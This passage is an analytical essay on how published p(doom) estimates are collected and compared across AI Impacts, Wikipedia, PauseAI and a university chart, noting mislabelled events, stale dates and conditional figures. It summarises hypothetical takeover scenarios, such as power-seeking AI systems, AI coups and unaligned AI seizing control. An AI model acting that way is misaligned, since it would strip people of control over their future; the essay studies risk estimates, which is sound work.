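Christiano's row has a "Yes" beside his 10% from 2019, although he published a new set of figures in April 2023, more than seven months before the last edit to the page. He had given other numbers before then, and Astral Codex Ten listed him at 10–20% in March. The collators promised only the latest estimate they were aware of, so the "Yes" may reflect what they knew. But the table doesn't show when anyone last checked, and a reader in December 2023 would have taken a four-year-old figure for a current one. The 10% also measures lost value, as it did in Aird's database, but AI Impacts describes the column as the probability of a very bad outcome.

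Shah's 5% may have been out of date too, since the table has no row for his probable move to about 9% in 2020.

For Buck Shlegeris and Katja Grace, the table replaces an old figure with a newer one, but the two figures are estimates for different events.

| Estimator | Older row ("No") | Newer row ("Yes") |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | 50%, "AI-induced existential risk" (2020) | 25%, AI coup (2023) |
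| Katja Grace | 7%, AI destroys the world (2022) | 19%, bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labor (2023) |

Going by these descriptions, neither pair of figures shows a change of mind. An existential catastrophe could happen without an AI coup, for instance if a small group of people used AI to seize power permanently, so Shlegeris could have believed both of his figures at once.

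In the 2023 talk he gave the 25% as his overall p(doom), adding that it fluctuated wildly from day to day. He wrote afterwards that his estimate of existential risk from AI used to be much higher. So the 25% probably replaces the 50%, and the table's mistake is in how it describes the 25%. That description may have come from the rest of the talk, which was mostly about how a company might stop its AI systems from staging a coup.

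Grace's row has the same fault, and her talk, *Will AI end everything?* (2023), shows how it could arise. Grace runs AI Impacts. She devoted nearly all of the talk to one argument, about where "cognitive labor" will go, by which she meant useful thinking done by people or machines. She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents, with goals of their own. Agents would get to spend half of their thinking on those goals and would also gain control of 20% of the thinking done by the other systems. Half of their goals would be bad. The share of AI thinking that serves bad goals is then

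(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.142

which she gave as 14%. That is a share of thinking, and she wanted to know how often the bad side would have more of it than the good. A fuller model, still on numbers she called made up, put this at 27% of possible worlds. She then lowered the result, because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way and because people own things other than thinking.

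| Figure in Grace's talk | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 14% | Share of AI thinking that serves bad goals |
| 27% | Worlds where bad goals get more thinking than good ones |
| 18% | Doom by way of AI agents with bad goals |
| 19% | Doom overall |

AI Impacts took the value from the last line and the description from the line above it. The values on the two lines differ by only one percentage point, but the description might lead a reader who wants Grace's estimate of the total risk to add something for people misusing AI, which her 19% already covers. Grace also told her audience not to listen to the number very much, since she might change it the next day.

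Her earlier 7% comes from a podcast interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI, AI Expert Surveys*, where she gave it as her probability that "AI destroys the world". Some of the rise to 19% could be due to the wording. At the start of the talk, she distinguished between AI killing everyone and AI taking control of the long-term future, and said she was mostly interested in AI taking control. "Destroys the world" sounds closer to killing everyone. Still, both are overall figures from the same person a year or so apart, and they are easier to compare than they look in the table.

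### Gleave's three rows

Aird had left Adam Gleave's answer out of his database because he couldn't tell what Gleave was estimating. AI Impacts, which had conducted the interview, gave the answer three rows in its table. Its transcript, *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), helps to show who was right.

Asya Bergal asked Gleave to imagine a world with no separate AI safety movement, and to give the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" there. Gleave asked whether she meant the chance that it does cause a significant risk of harm, and she said yes. He answered 60 or 70%, given that someone creates advanced AI. He said an unconditional figure would be much harder to give, because other things could make humanity stop developing AI. Robert Long then asked how far dedicated work could bring the number down. Gleave thought it could fall to 30–40% if the safety community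 kept growing at its current pace, and to 10–20% at best.

The 30–40% figure is marked "Yes", presumably because it describes the effort Gleave expected. But it assumes that advanced AI exists, so by AI Impacts' definition it is conditional and should be marked "No". The description leaves this assumption out. If Gleave had put the chance of advanced AI at 80%, his unconditional figure would have been 24–32%.

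A bigger problem is which event Gleave was estimating. Earlier in the same interview, he had said he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out okay even with no safety community. That is hard to reconcile with a 60–70% chance of catastrophe in the same circumstances, so he was probably estimating something milder, such as the chance that the danger turns out to be real. AI Impacts had interviewed him as one of several people more optimistic than most of those worried about AI. But in the 2023 table, the midpoint of his "Yes" row ties with the forecaster Eli Lifland's 35% as the fourth-highest of the fifteen estimates.

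Aird's doubts seem justified, but leaving out Gleave's estimates also lost some information. Gleave's three rows include a world with more safety effort than expected, which no row on Aird's conditional sheet does. By Gleave's numbers, going from no safety effort to the expected amount lowers whatever he was estimating by about 30 points, and going from there to the best case lowers it by another 20. The ratios may be meaningful even if the event stays vague, but a reader who filters on "Yes" won't see them.

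If the table had a notes column, a note based on the transcript could have cleared up much of this. "Conditional on advanced AI; level of harm unclear" would have been enough.

### Multiplying steps and adding scenarios

The table doesn't label estimates by method, but below it AI Impacts describes two "framings" that people use to reach a number, and gives an example of each. It adds that some people give a probability without describing any framing.

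The more common method is to break the route to disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. In the example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 from AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position. AI Impacts calls these APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategic"). Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened.

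| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
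| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table rounds this to 5% and marks it superseded, because in 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising only the two 40% steps to 57% would be enough to roughly double the product, to 10.4%.

Readers can also use the steps to compare his estimate with those of people who start from a different assumption, which they could not do with the 5% figure alone. His last four steps multiply to 9.9%, the closest his model comes to an estimate that, like Gleave's, takes advanced AI for granted.

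Grace thought her own argument probably committed the "multiple stage fallacy". The worry is that splitting an event into many steps and giving each a modest probability will produce a low total whatever the truth is. She guessed that this was fine in her case, but said people disagree about it.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Carlsmith's model and got 77%. His row and Carlsmith's are among the few in the table that readers can compare directly, because the event and the deadline are identical. Lifland also used the model, according to AI Impacts, but his row is for a "misaligned takeover this century". Several others had similar models, but AI Impacts doesn't name them, so for most rows a reader can't tell whether the figure was calculated or a hunch. Another column, with "steps", "scenarios" or "none given", would easily have fixed that.

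The other framing is to list the ways the century could go, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, listed thirteen. The most likely, at 43%, is that people build capable and aligned AI and survive the century, but without ending the period in which they might destroy themselves. He gives a 22% chance that no very capable AI is built this century.

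Five scenarios count as existential risk from AI. An unaligned AI takes sole control of the world (13%), or kills everyone (1%). Some group of people takes over the world using AI (4%), or does so and causes human extinction in the process (0.2%). The last is a future in which AI broadly shares human values but people ruin it by abusing animals or digital minds (7%). Together:

13 + 1 + 4 + 0.2 + 7 = 25.2%

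All thirteen scenarios add up to 100.5%, which is presumably rounding. Scaling them to 100% would change the total only to 25.1%.

The same list answers other questions that people in the table were asked, or chose to answer.

| Event | Wildeford's scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 13 + 1 + 4 + 0.2 + 7 | 25.2% |
| Unaligned AI takes over or kills everyone | 13 + 1 | 14% |
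| AI leads to human extinction | 1 + 0.2 | 1.2% |

Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI only, so the 14% is the fairer comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that AI will kill literally everyone, so his "~1" should be compared with the 1.2%. The probability column mixes answers to all three kinds of question, and for most people there is no breakdown that would let a reader convert one kind of answer into another.

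Wildeford's own row lists 22%, not 25.2%. AI Impacts explains that it includes the breakdowns only to show how the methods work, and that both he and Carlsmith had changed their estimates since publishing them. Of the two older figures, only Carlsmith's has its own row. The source given for Wildeford's 22% is "Slack channel & private conversation". Aird had accepted forum comments and interview remarks, which readers could look up, but nobody outside the conversation can check what Wildeford was asked, which scenarios he counted or whether he attached a condition.

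The entry also conflicts with the "Most Recent?" column beside it, which is supposed to refer to a person's latest public estimate. The figure came from a private conversation, so the "Yes" should go with the 25.2%. AI Impacts was probably trying to give Wildeford's real opinion at the time, which is reasonable, and it was open about where the number came from. Listing both figures, with the published one first, would have served readers better.

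### An older dataset with written rules

AI Impacts had dealt with similar problems years before, in a collection of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the original collection, which MIRI had commissioned. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the rules he had used to turn each statement into a single "median" date. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with 50% likelihood, he took that year. For vague phrases such as "during this century", he read extracts from the source and made a judgment. Every date he used was either in the prediction or the midpoint of a range.

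He also released a version of the data without his own dates and asked others to choose their criteria before coding the statements. His rules did not cover predictions that their authors had since abandoned. He counted his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, but told readers that he no longer stood by it.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI predictions dataset* (2015) cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The editors removed summary results from surveys, duplicates, and predictions that didn't seem to be about general AI. They also removed the extra predictions when one person had made several less than ten years apart. They recorded their reasons for most of the deletions on a separate sheet, so that anyone could dispute a particular cut.

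AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong's rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though people who say these things probably mean nearly the same.

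The new rule also produces odd results. It records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as expecting it from 3000, however soon they really expect it. The choice of rule also changes the median. For the same 65 predictions, Armstrong's method gives a median of 2030, while AI Impacts' two dates have medians of 2037 and 2033.

None of these rules appears with the 2023 table. The ten-year rule would have left one row per person, as the "Yes" does, but if the collators kept the newest row, Shah's would be the conditional 33–70%. It would have been more useful to adapt the two dates into a lower and an upper bound on each probability. Carlsmith's "0.1+" would then have a lower bound of 10% and no upper bound. The existing table puts it a few rows above Ord's plain 0.1, and a copy that dropped the plus sign would make the two equal.

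## Wikipedia's table and the PauseAI list, 2023 to 2026

AI Impacts last edited its table in December 2023. By then, the term p(doom) was in public use. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined it in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and journalists and podcast hosts began asking well-known people for their p(doom) after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Wikipedia, in its article on the term, and PauseAI both list the answers, and both lists have kept changing since.

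On 5 December 2026 Wikipedia's table listed 39 people, with columns for name, picture, value, date, notes and reference. The notes describe the people ("CEO of Anthropic") rather than what they were estimating, and no column records the event, time horizon, condition or method. Thirteen rows have a footnote on the value, which sometimes supplies one of these details. For the other 26, readers have to open the source to find them.

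The editors know about the problem, since the article mentions critics who complain that the term leaves unclear what counts as doom, by when and on what assumptions. They keep surveys out of the table, but the introduction cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% for human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Few of the table's 39 rows state the outcome and time frame that clearly.

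### What gets a person in

The article has no written inclusion rule. Most people in the table are AI researchers or heads of AI companies, but it also includes two technology journalists (Casey Newton and Kevin Roose), the live streamer Destiny, and Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The first row belongs to a software engineer who goes by the name 15.

In practice, people seem to get into the table by being fairly well known and having given a number in public. At least 15 of the values come from podcasts or videos. Four of those come from one show, Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, makes a point of asking guests for their p(doom). Joseph Carlsmith, who published a probability for every step of his argument, isn't in the table. Aird's database also included offhand remarks, but it was open to estimates like Carlsmith's too.

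Copies of the article on two other websites, both titled *P(doom)*, show earlier stages of the table, which had 33 people in August 2025 and 31 in March 2026. Both copies have the heading "Notable P(doom) values", which leaves unclear whether the person or the value has to be notable. The forecaster Eli Lifland and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, are in the first copy but not the second. Of the two, only Duvenaud is in the current table. The article doesn't explain such changes, whereas Aird listed the sources he had left out and usually explained why.

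The March 2026 copy also has a row for Roko Mijic, an internet writer, with a value of −60% to −50%. He had posted that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". Checking that each value was between 0% and 100% would have excluded the row, which somebody has since removed.

### Words made into numbers

The table lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at ">0%". Neither gave a number. According to the footnotes, Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully". Almost everyone else in the table also thinks the probability is above zero, so ">0%" doesn't show how worried the two men are.

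The entries for Altman and Hassabis can still affect an average. If a reader treats every bound as exact and uses the midpoint of each range and the lower of Geoffrey Hinton's two values, the median of the 39 values is 17.5% and the mean is 34.4%. This method counts Altman and Hassabis as zeros, and leaving them out raises the median to 20% and the mean to 36.2%. It would have been better to record them as Aird recorded Frank Tipler, with a quotation and an empty value cell.

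Turning a verbal estimate into a number does less harm when the wording is extreme. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner and suffocating him. That chance is so close to zero that "c. 0%" is a fair translation.

The footnote to Yann LeCun's "<0.01%" gives his comparison, "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets over the next century is one in a million, or 0.0001%, which is a hundred times lower than the number in LeCun's cell. If LeCun offered only the comparison, someone else chose the 0.01% figure.

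The August 2025 copy also listed 0% for the computer scientist Richard Sutton, but for a more unusual reason. According to its footnote, he ruled out an existential catastrophe from AI because he did not consider human extinction necessarily bad. This is a view about what counts as a catastrophe, so he could have thought extinction quite likely and still been listed at 0%, alongside people who think it won't happen.

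The table lists Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%. The figure comes from his 2022 post about a "nearcast", a scenario in which people develop transformative AI very soon. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. He was rejecting confident views in either direction, but the table makes this look like a range for his own p(doom), identical to the one for the AI researcher Jan Leike. Karnofsky's row at least has a footnote that quotes him, including the condition.

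Even so, the new value is an improvement. Both older copies listed Karnofsky's estimate as a flat 50%. Astral Codex Ten listed the same number in March 2023 but added that he had given it "on a somewhat related question". Wikipedia's table had no such warning.

### Old answers with new dates

Nine of the 39 rows have no date. In the other 30, the date can be when the person gave the estimate, when a news outlet reported it, or when a Wikipedia editor looked it up.

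| Person | Value | Date in the table | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | 8 October 2023 | A news article about his 2020 book |
| Shane Legg | c. 5–50% | 23 May 2025 | The day an editor retrieved a 2011 interview |
| Grady Booch | c. 0% | 7 December 2023 | Probably 12 July 2023, with day and month swapped |
| Dan Hendrycks | >80% | 7 December 2023 | Probably the same |

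In both older copies, the values for Booch, Hendrycks, Leike, Newton and Eliezer Yudkowsky come from one Fast Company article of 12 July 2023. Leike's row now has that date, the rows for Booch and Hendrycks have the swapped date, and the rows for Newton and Yudkowsky have no date.

Legg's date is the most misleading, because his estimate is 14 years older than the date given. He co-founded DeepMind and is now its Chief AGI Scientist, so a reader would take the row for his opinion after several years of rapid progress in AI. The estimate comes from his reply to a LessWrong user who had emailed him questions, including one about the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the first, he said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He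 did not think anybody had a good estimate.

The table leaves out Legg's one-year horizon, his condition that the AI was badly done, and his admission that he didn't know. It also lists 5–50% for Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive. The footnote to Aaronson's entry shows that he was answering a much broader question than Legg was.

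### When someone gives a new figure

Editors have kept some rows up to date. Between the two older copies, they changed the estimate for Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, from about 10% to 12% and the estimate for the writer Zvi Mowshowitz from 60% to 70%, and replaced the sources for both. The August 2025 copy cites two items from late 2023 for Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%. By March 2026, editors had replaced them with a September 2025 Axios article, whose headline quotes him as seeing "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", and changed the date to match, but left the value at 10–25%.

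Either 10–25% dated 2023 or 25% dated 2025 would match a source. The current row suggests that Amodei repeated his old range in 2025. Someone who uses midpoints would record 17.5% for him, even though his latest answer was 25%. It is also unclear whether "really, really badly" meant an existential catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio's value in the table changed from 50% to 20%, although he hadn't given a new estimate. Both older copies list 50% and cite an Australian ABC report from July 2023, in which he said he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so the 20% must also depend on something else, but he doesn't give 50% as his total anywhere in the report.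 Somebody probably copied one of the inputs. The 50% figure, two and a half times his estimate, stayed in the table for at least seven months.

Aaronson's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person has changed their mind. In early 2023 he wrote on his blog about a "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this as his estimate of the risk, and Mowshowitz asked him why it was only 2%.

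Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so and that his answer depended on the wording. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century much higher than 2%, because of dangers such as nuclear war and the collapse of ecosystems. He expected AI to be involved in any catastrophe, because it would be part of everything people did. He gave about 2% for a narrower question, whether the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Within days, Astral Codex Ten listed him at 2% without including the question he had answered.

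Wikipedia added Aaronson after March 2026, at 5–50%. According to the footnote, the value depends on the definition of doom and covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI has a causal role. This range is 2.5 to 25 times the 2% on the PauseAI list, but it includes the catastrophes that he set aside in 2023 and already considered much more likely than 2%. The two figures therefore can't show whether he has become more worried since, though he may well have.

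### Conditions in the footnotes

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, is listed at 50%. A footnote adds the condition "If artificial superintelligence is created". The value column gives the same number for Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of Stability AI, who simply posted "My P(doom) is 50%".

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has ">10%", close to Ord's 10%. But Hubinger's footnote limits it to human extinction within a decade of 2026, while Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over about a century. At a constant risk, 10% per decade compounds to

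1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651

or 65% per century. Hubinger surely doesn't expect the same risk every decade, so nobody should attribute the 65% to him. Still, his answer is much more alarming than Ord's, and a reader would only learn that from the footnote.

Geoffrey Hinton's row is the best in the table because it gives two values and labels each one. In June 2024 he gave more than 50% based on his own reasoning alone (his independent impression) and 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions (his all-things-considered estimate). The all-things-considered estimate is the one to use as his best guess, but the independent impression is better for averaging many experts because it avoids counting shared opinions several times. The other 38 rows don't show which kind of estimate they contain.

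### Christiano's 50%

Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his estimates on 27 April 2023, because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. Six days later The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'", and for years this article was the only source for his row in Wikipedia's table. His breakdown contains several numbers that someone compiling estimates could have used.

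| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI takes over, including later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. The last row is the sum of three parts:

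22% (AI takeover) + 9% (most humans die for other reasons) + 15% (other ways of ruining the future) = 46%

The last part includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. Wikipedia rounds this total to 50%. The rounding is harmless, because Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure and said he might give 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

The choice of Christiano's 46% over his 22% for takeover matters more. Wikipedia's article defines P(doom) as the probability of existential catastrophe "as a result of" AI. The 46% includes cases where people survive AI itself but the faster pace of change lets something else kill them soon after. Christiano thought there was a good chance of this, and he wrote that he wouldn't call it "from AI". By his reading, the 22% is probably closer to what the column is meant to record. Using it would put him just above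 Bengio instead of level with Irving and Mostaque.

He also said only the 15% had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that number, and "definitely" not to the others.

Christiano's row now has a footnote that explains the 50% and links to his breakdown. An editor retrieved the breakdown on 7 October 2026, the day after someone retrieved Karnofsky's 2022 post, so one person may have been checking several rows against their original sources. The footnote makes a small mistake in giving about 20% for human extinction, because his 20% was for most humans dying, which he told a commenter meant more than half.

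### PauseAI's ranking

In May 2026 PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* had 31 entries: 22 people, four groups and five dangers unrelated to AI. The five are one trigger pull in Russian roulette, ten pulls, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The page ends with an invitation to join the campaign, on the grounds that "however high your p(doom) is", readers probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future.

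PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". It still ranks all the estimates in one column, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks doom is all but certain, at the top.

The comparisons do help people who have no feel for probabilities. One pull of the trigger with a single bullet in six chambers is a risk of 1/6, or 16.7%. Ten pulls, spinning the cylinder before each, come to

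1 − (5/6)^10 = 0.838

or about 84%. But these are known odds of one person dying in one evening. A reader who sees Amodei's number next to a revolver could easily think that someone had worked out both in the same way. The shark attack has a horizon of one year, and most of the AI estimates around it have none.

The definition at the top of PauseAI's page is wider than Wikipedia's. It covers "very bad outcomes", and its examples include a biological weapon killing a large part of the population and society collapsing after a cyberattack. Humanity might recover from either. The note beside the entry for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) shows how much the definition affects the figure. Domain experts in the same study gave 3% for existential risk from AI but 12% for an AI catastrophe. The 12% fits PauseAI's definition better.

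The column also mixes survey results with individuals' estimates. PauseAI ranks machine learning researchers by their mean answer and gives the median, 5–10%, in a note. In the 2023 survey listed on Wikipedia, the mean was nearly three times the median. Another entry is the mean answer of 44 AI safety researchers surveyed in 2021. When that survey came out, a commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* found the result notably higher than ten or so earlier estimates. The commenter knew that those estimates covered different events and time horizons, but compared the numbers anyway and recommended taking the result with "oodles of salt".

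Some of the notes in PauseAI's list are more informative than anything in Wikipedia's table. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, puts his p(doom) at 40% and explains that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether his own campaign succeeds. If a pause would prevent doom and accounts for more than half of the 60%, his probability of no pause is at most 70%, and his risk of doom without one is at least 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If the pause accounts for all of the 60%, that risk is 100%.

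The PauseAI list also prompted a new estimate. On 12 March 2024 Yampolskiy posted "I am at 99.999999%" with a link to PauseAI's page. Wikipedia now cites the post and combines it with a figure from a June 2024 Business Insider article to give a range of 99.9%–99.999999%. The first number leaves humanity one chance in a thousand and the second one in a hundred million, so the range is wider than it looks. A range usually suggests that the person is unsure between its ends, but this one combines two separate statements, and the later statement gave the lower figure.

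### Should anyone collect these numbers?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, from January 2024, Isaac King argues that people should drop the term because it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years, soon after human-level AI or soon after superintelligence, among other things. People who argue about these numbers may disagree over whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, how quickly superintelligence would follow, or how hard it would be to align, and a number alone doesn't show which. King adds in a footnote that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone. Wikipedia's table lists Fridman at 10%, four rows above Hubinger's estimate, which covers a decade.

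A reply to King gives an example of how two people can misunderstand each other. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, because she thinks humans will very probably lose power to AI. Bob says his is 5%, because he takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone. He also thinks a loss of power is 95% likely, but finds it acceptable for the sake of progress. They disagree only about whether that future is acceptable, but Alice thinks Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

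People can also give the same number while expecting different outcomes. A commenter on *Taboo p(doom)* describes two such people, one of whom expects AI to kill everyone for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and people may live very good lives. Preventing these outcomes could take quite different measures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. That person's p(doom) could be below 10% or far above it, depending on whether "doom" includes disempowerment, and neither list requires a definition.

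The distinctions don't always matter. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Stop talking about p(doom)* noted that if one AI system quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone, the risk in the few years after human-level AI is nearly the whole risk. But the commenter thought people now worry about a much greater variety of scenarios. Someone who expects today's methods to fail but later ones to be dangerous might give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

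King's second complaint is that many people find explicit probabilities strange, and when the claim is strange too, they reject both. He would define the event precisely for people who are used to probabilities and tell everyone else something like "It's risky." He also dislikes that p(doom) has become a badge of membership among people who worry about AI.

Yudkowsky doesn't like the question either. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reports that he would rather ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. People compiling estimates have listed him anyway, as ">90%" on Astral Codex Ten, "~1" at AI Impacts and ">95%" on Wikipedia.

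Commenters questioned his alternative, asking who would carry out the policy, why it had to be a single one, and whether "prevent" meant a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or zero. One thought it reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover and objected only to "doom", because the term mixes takeover, extinction and the loss of the future's value. Someone compiling estimates could address that objection by listing takeover and extinction in separate columns, with blanks where people hadn't given a figure.

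Shapira defends the question more modestly. He thinks the answer gives about one bit of information, but an important one. He concedes that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests answer outside that range or reject the question, and he finds that their policy views often follow from this. In one debate, Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball less than 0.1%, a difference Shapira thought explained most of their disagreement.

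Wikipedia's table holds up fairly well by that standard. Bengio (20% or 50%), Amodei (17.5% or 25%) and Christiano (22% or 46%) are in the middle band whichever figure is used. Irving stays there too unless he thinks superintelligence is less than 20% likely. Only a few of the problems, such as the different questions behind Aaronson's two answers, could move someone into another band. The table is a poor guide to who is more worried within the middle band, although readers naturally look for that in a column of percentages.

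### Sorting by reasons

A chart that accompanies William Leiss and Richard Smith's book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk* takes a different approach. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* (2026) still plots each estimate on a scale from 0 to 100%, and draws a range where the person gave one. But it sorts people by whether they think external control of AI is enough:

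| Group | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Tractable | External control suffices |
| Serious | Solvable with effort |
| Severe | External control is inadequate |
| Near-certain | Alignment is unsolvable |

A ranking can hide disagreement about the problem. Two people may both estimate 20%, one because they think control is easy but expect governments to neglect it, and the other because they think control is nearly impossible but doubt that anyone will build the system.

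The collator has to interpret more, though. Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is hardly enough to place him in a group, and the chart's sources include social media posts, which may give no reasoning. The groups also don't cover every position. Someone might believe alignment is solvable but be nearly certain of disaster because companies won't take the time to solve it. That person would fit the label "near-certain" without sharing the reasoning listed beside it.

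The chart also marks people with a conflict of interest, which neither Wikipedia nor PauseAI does. According to a note, the mark is an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. It is useful because such people might have reasons to shade their answers in either direction, since a high number could frighten customers and regulators and a low one could look careless. The rule is slightly unclear, because the mark applies to anyone who "builds or funds" the systems in the legend, but only to people who lead or co-founded companies that build them in the note. An investor such as Marc Andreessen or an employee such as Hubinger could qualify under the first wording but not the second.

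Simon Fraser University also warns readers to be careful when comparing estimates directly, because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. Like PauseAI and AI Impacts, it attaches the warning to the whole collection, not to individual estimates.

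## How later writers use the listed figures

A writer who quotes a single figure from a list can easily leave out a warning that applies to the whole list. Wikipedia's table also has no column for the event each estimate refers to, so anyone who quotes it has to say what the numbers measure and can get it wrong.

### Wikipedia's values as extinction risks

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect from advanced AI: dominance by whoever builds it first, the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the replacement of many workers without an upheaval of civilization. The part on extinction lists six values from Wikipedia and describes them as estimates of the risk of "human extinction from losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

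In a footnote to the same sentence, Amadori and colleagues quote Wikipedia's wider definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes" as a result of AI. That includes disasters that people survive and disasters in which nobody loses control of an AI system. At least three of the six values don't fit the paper's narrower description.

| Estimator | Value in the paper | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
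| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI (46%) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | Whether he was optimistic about finding a good way forward ("kind of 50-50") |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, including through misuse and conflict |

Christiano's value is the furthest off. In his 2023 breakdown, he gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, so his probability that everyone dies that way can't be higher than 11%. The 50% is therefore at least four and a half times too high for the event that Amadori and colleagues name, whereas Wikipedia had only rounded his 46% to 50%.

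The paper contains a better figure for Hinton in an earlier footnote, which cites a Guardian article where he gave a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. Amadori and colleagues do keep Amodei's qualification, adding "including 'intentional misuse'" after his range. But a person who misuses an AI system has not lost control of it, so the qualification contradicts the description above the list.

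They may have meant "extinction" loosely, since they explain that their "extinction doctrine" also covers permanent subjugation and the collapse of civilization. Their reasons are that most people in this camp predict extinction and that the other outcomes are about as bad. Even then, Christiano's figure would be his 22% for an AI takeover, less than half the figure they print.

Their classification of opinions doesn't depend on any of the six numbers. But the numbers are meant to show readers how likely prominent people think extinction is, so using a figure for a different event is a serious error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, presents Christiano's views more carefully. It prints an illustration of his view of the future, credited to his 2023 post, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

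### PauseAI's values in an economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for the economic growth that AI might bring. They split the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period
- p₂: it then takes over the most important decisions
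- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong

Doom follows from a takeover by either of the last two routes, so

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Growiec and Prettner took nine estimates from PauseAI's page and chose four probabilities for each that come close to the listed total. For Hinton's 50% they chose 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6:

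0.7 × 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.479

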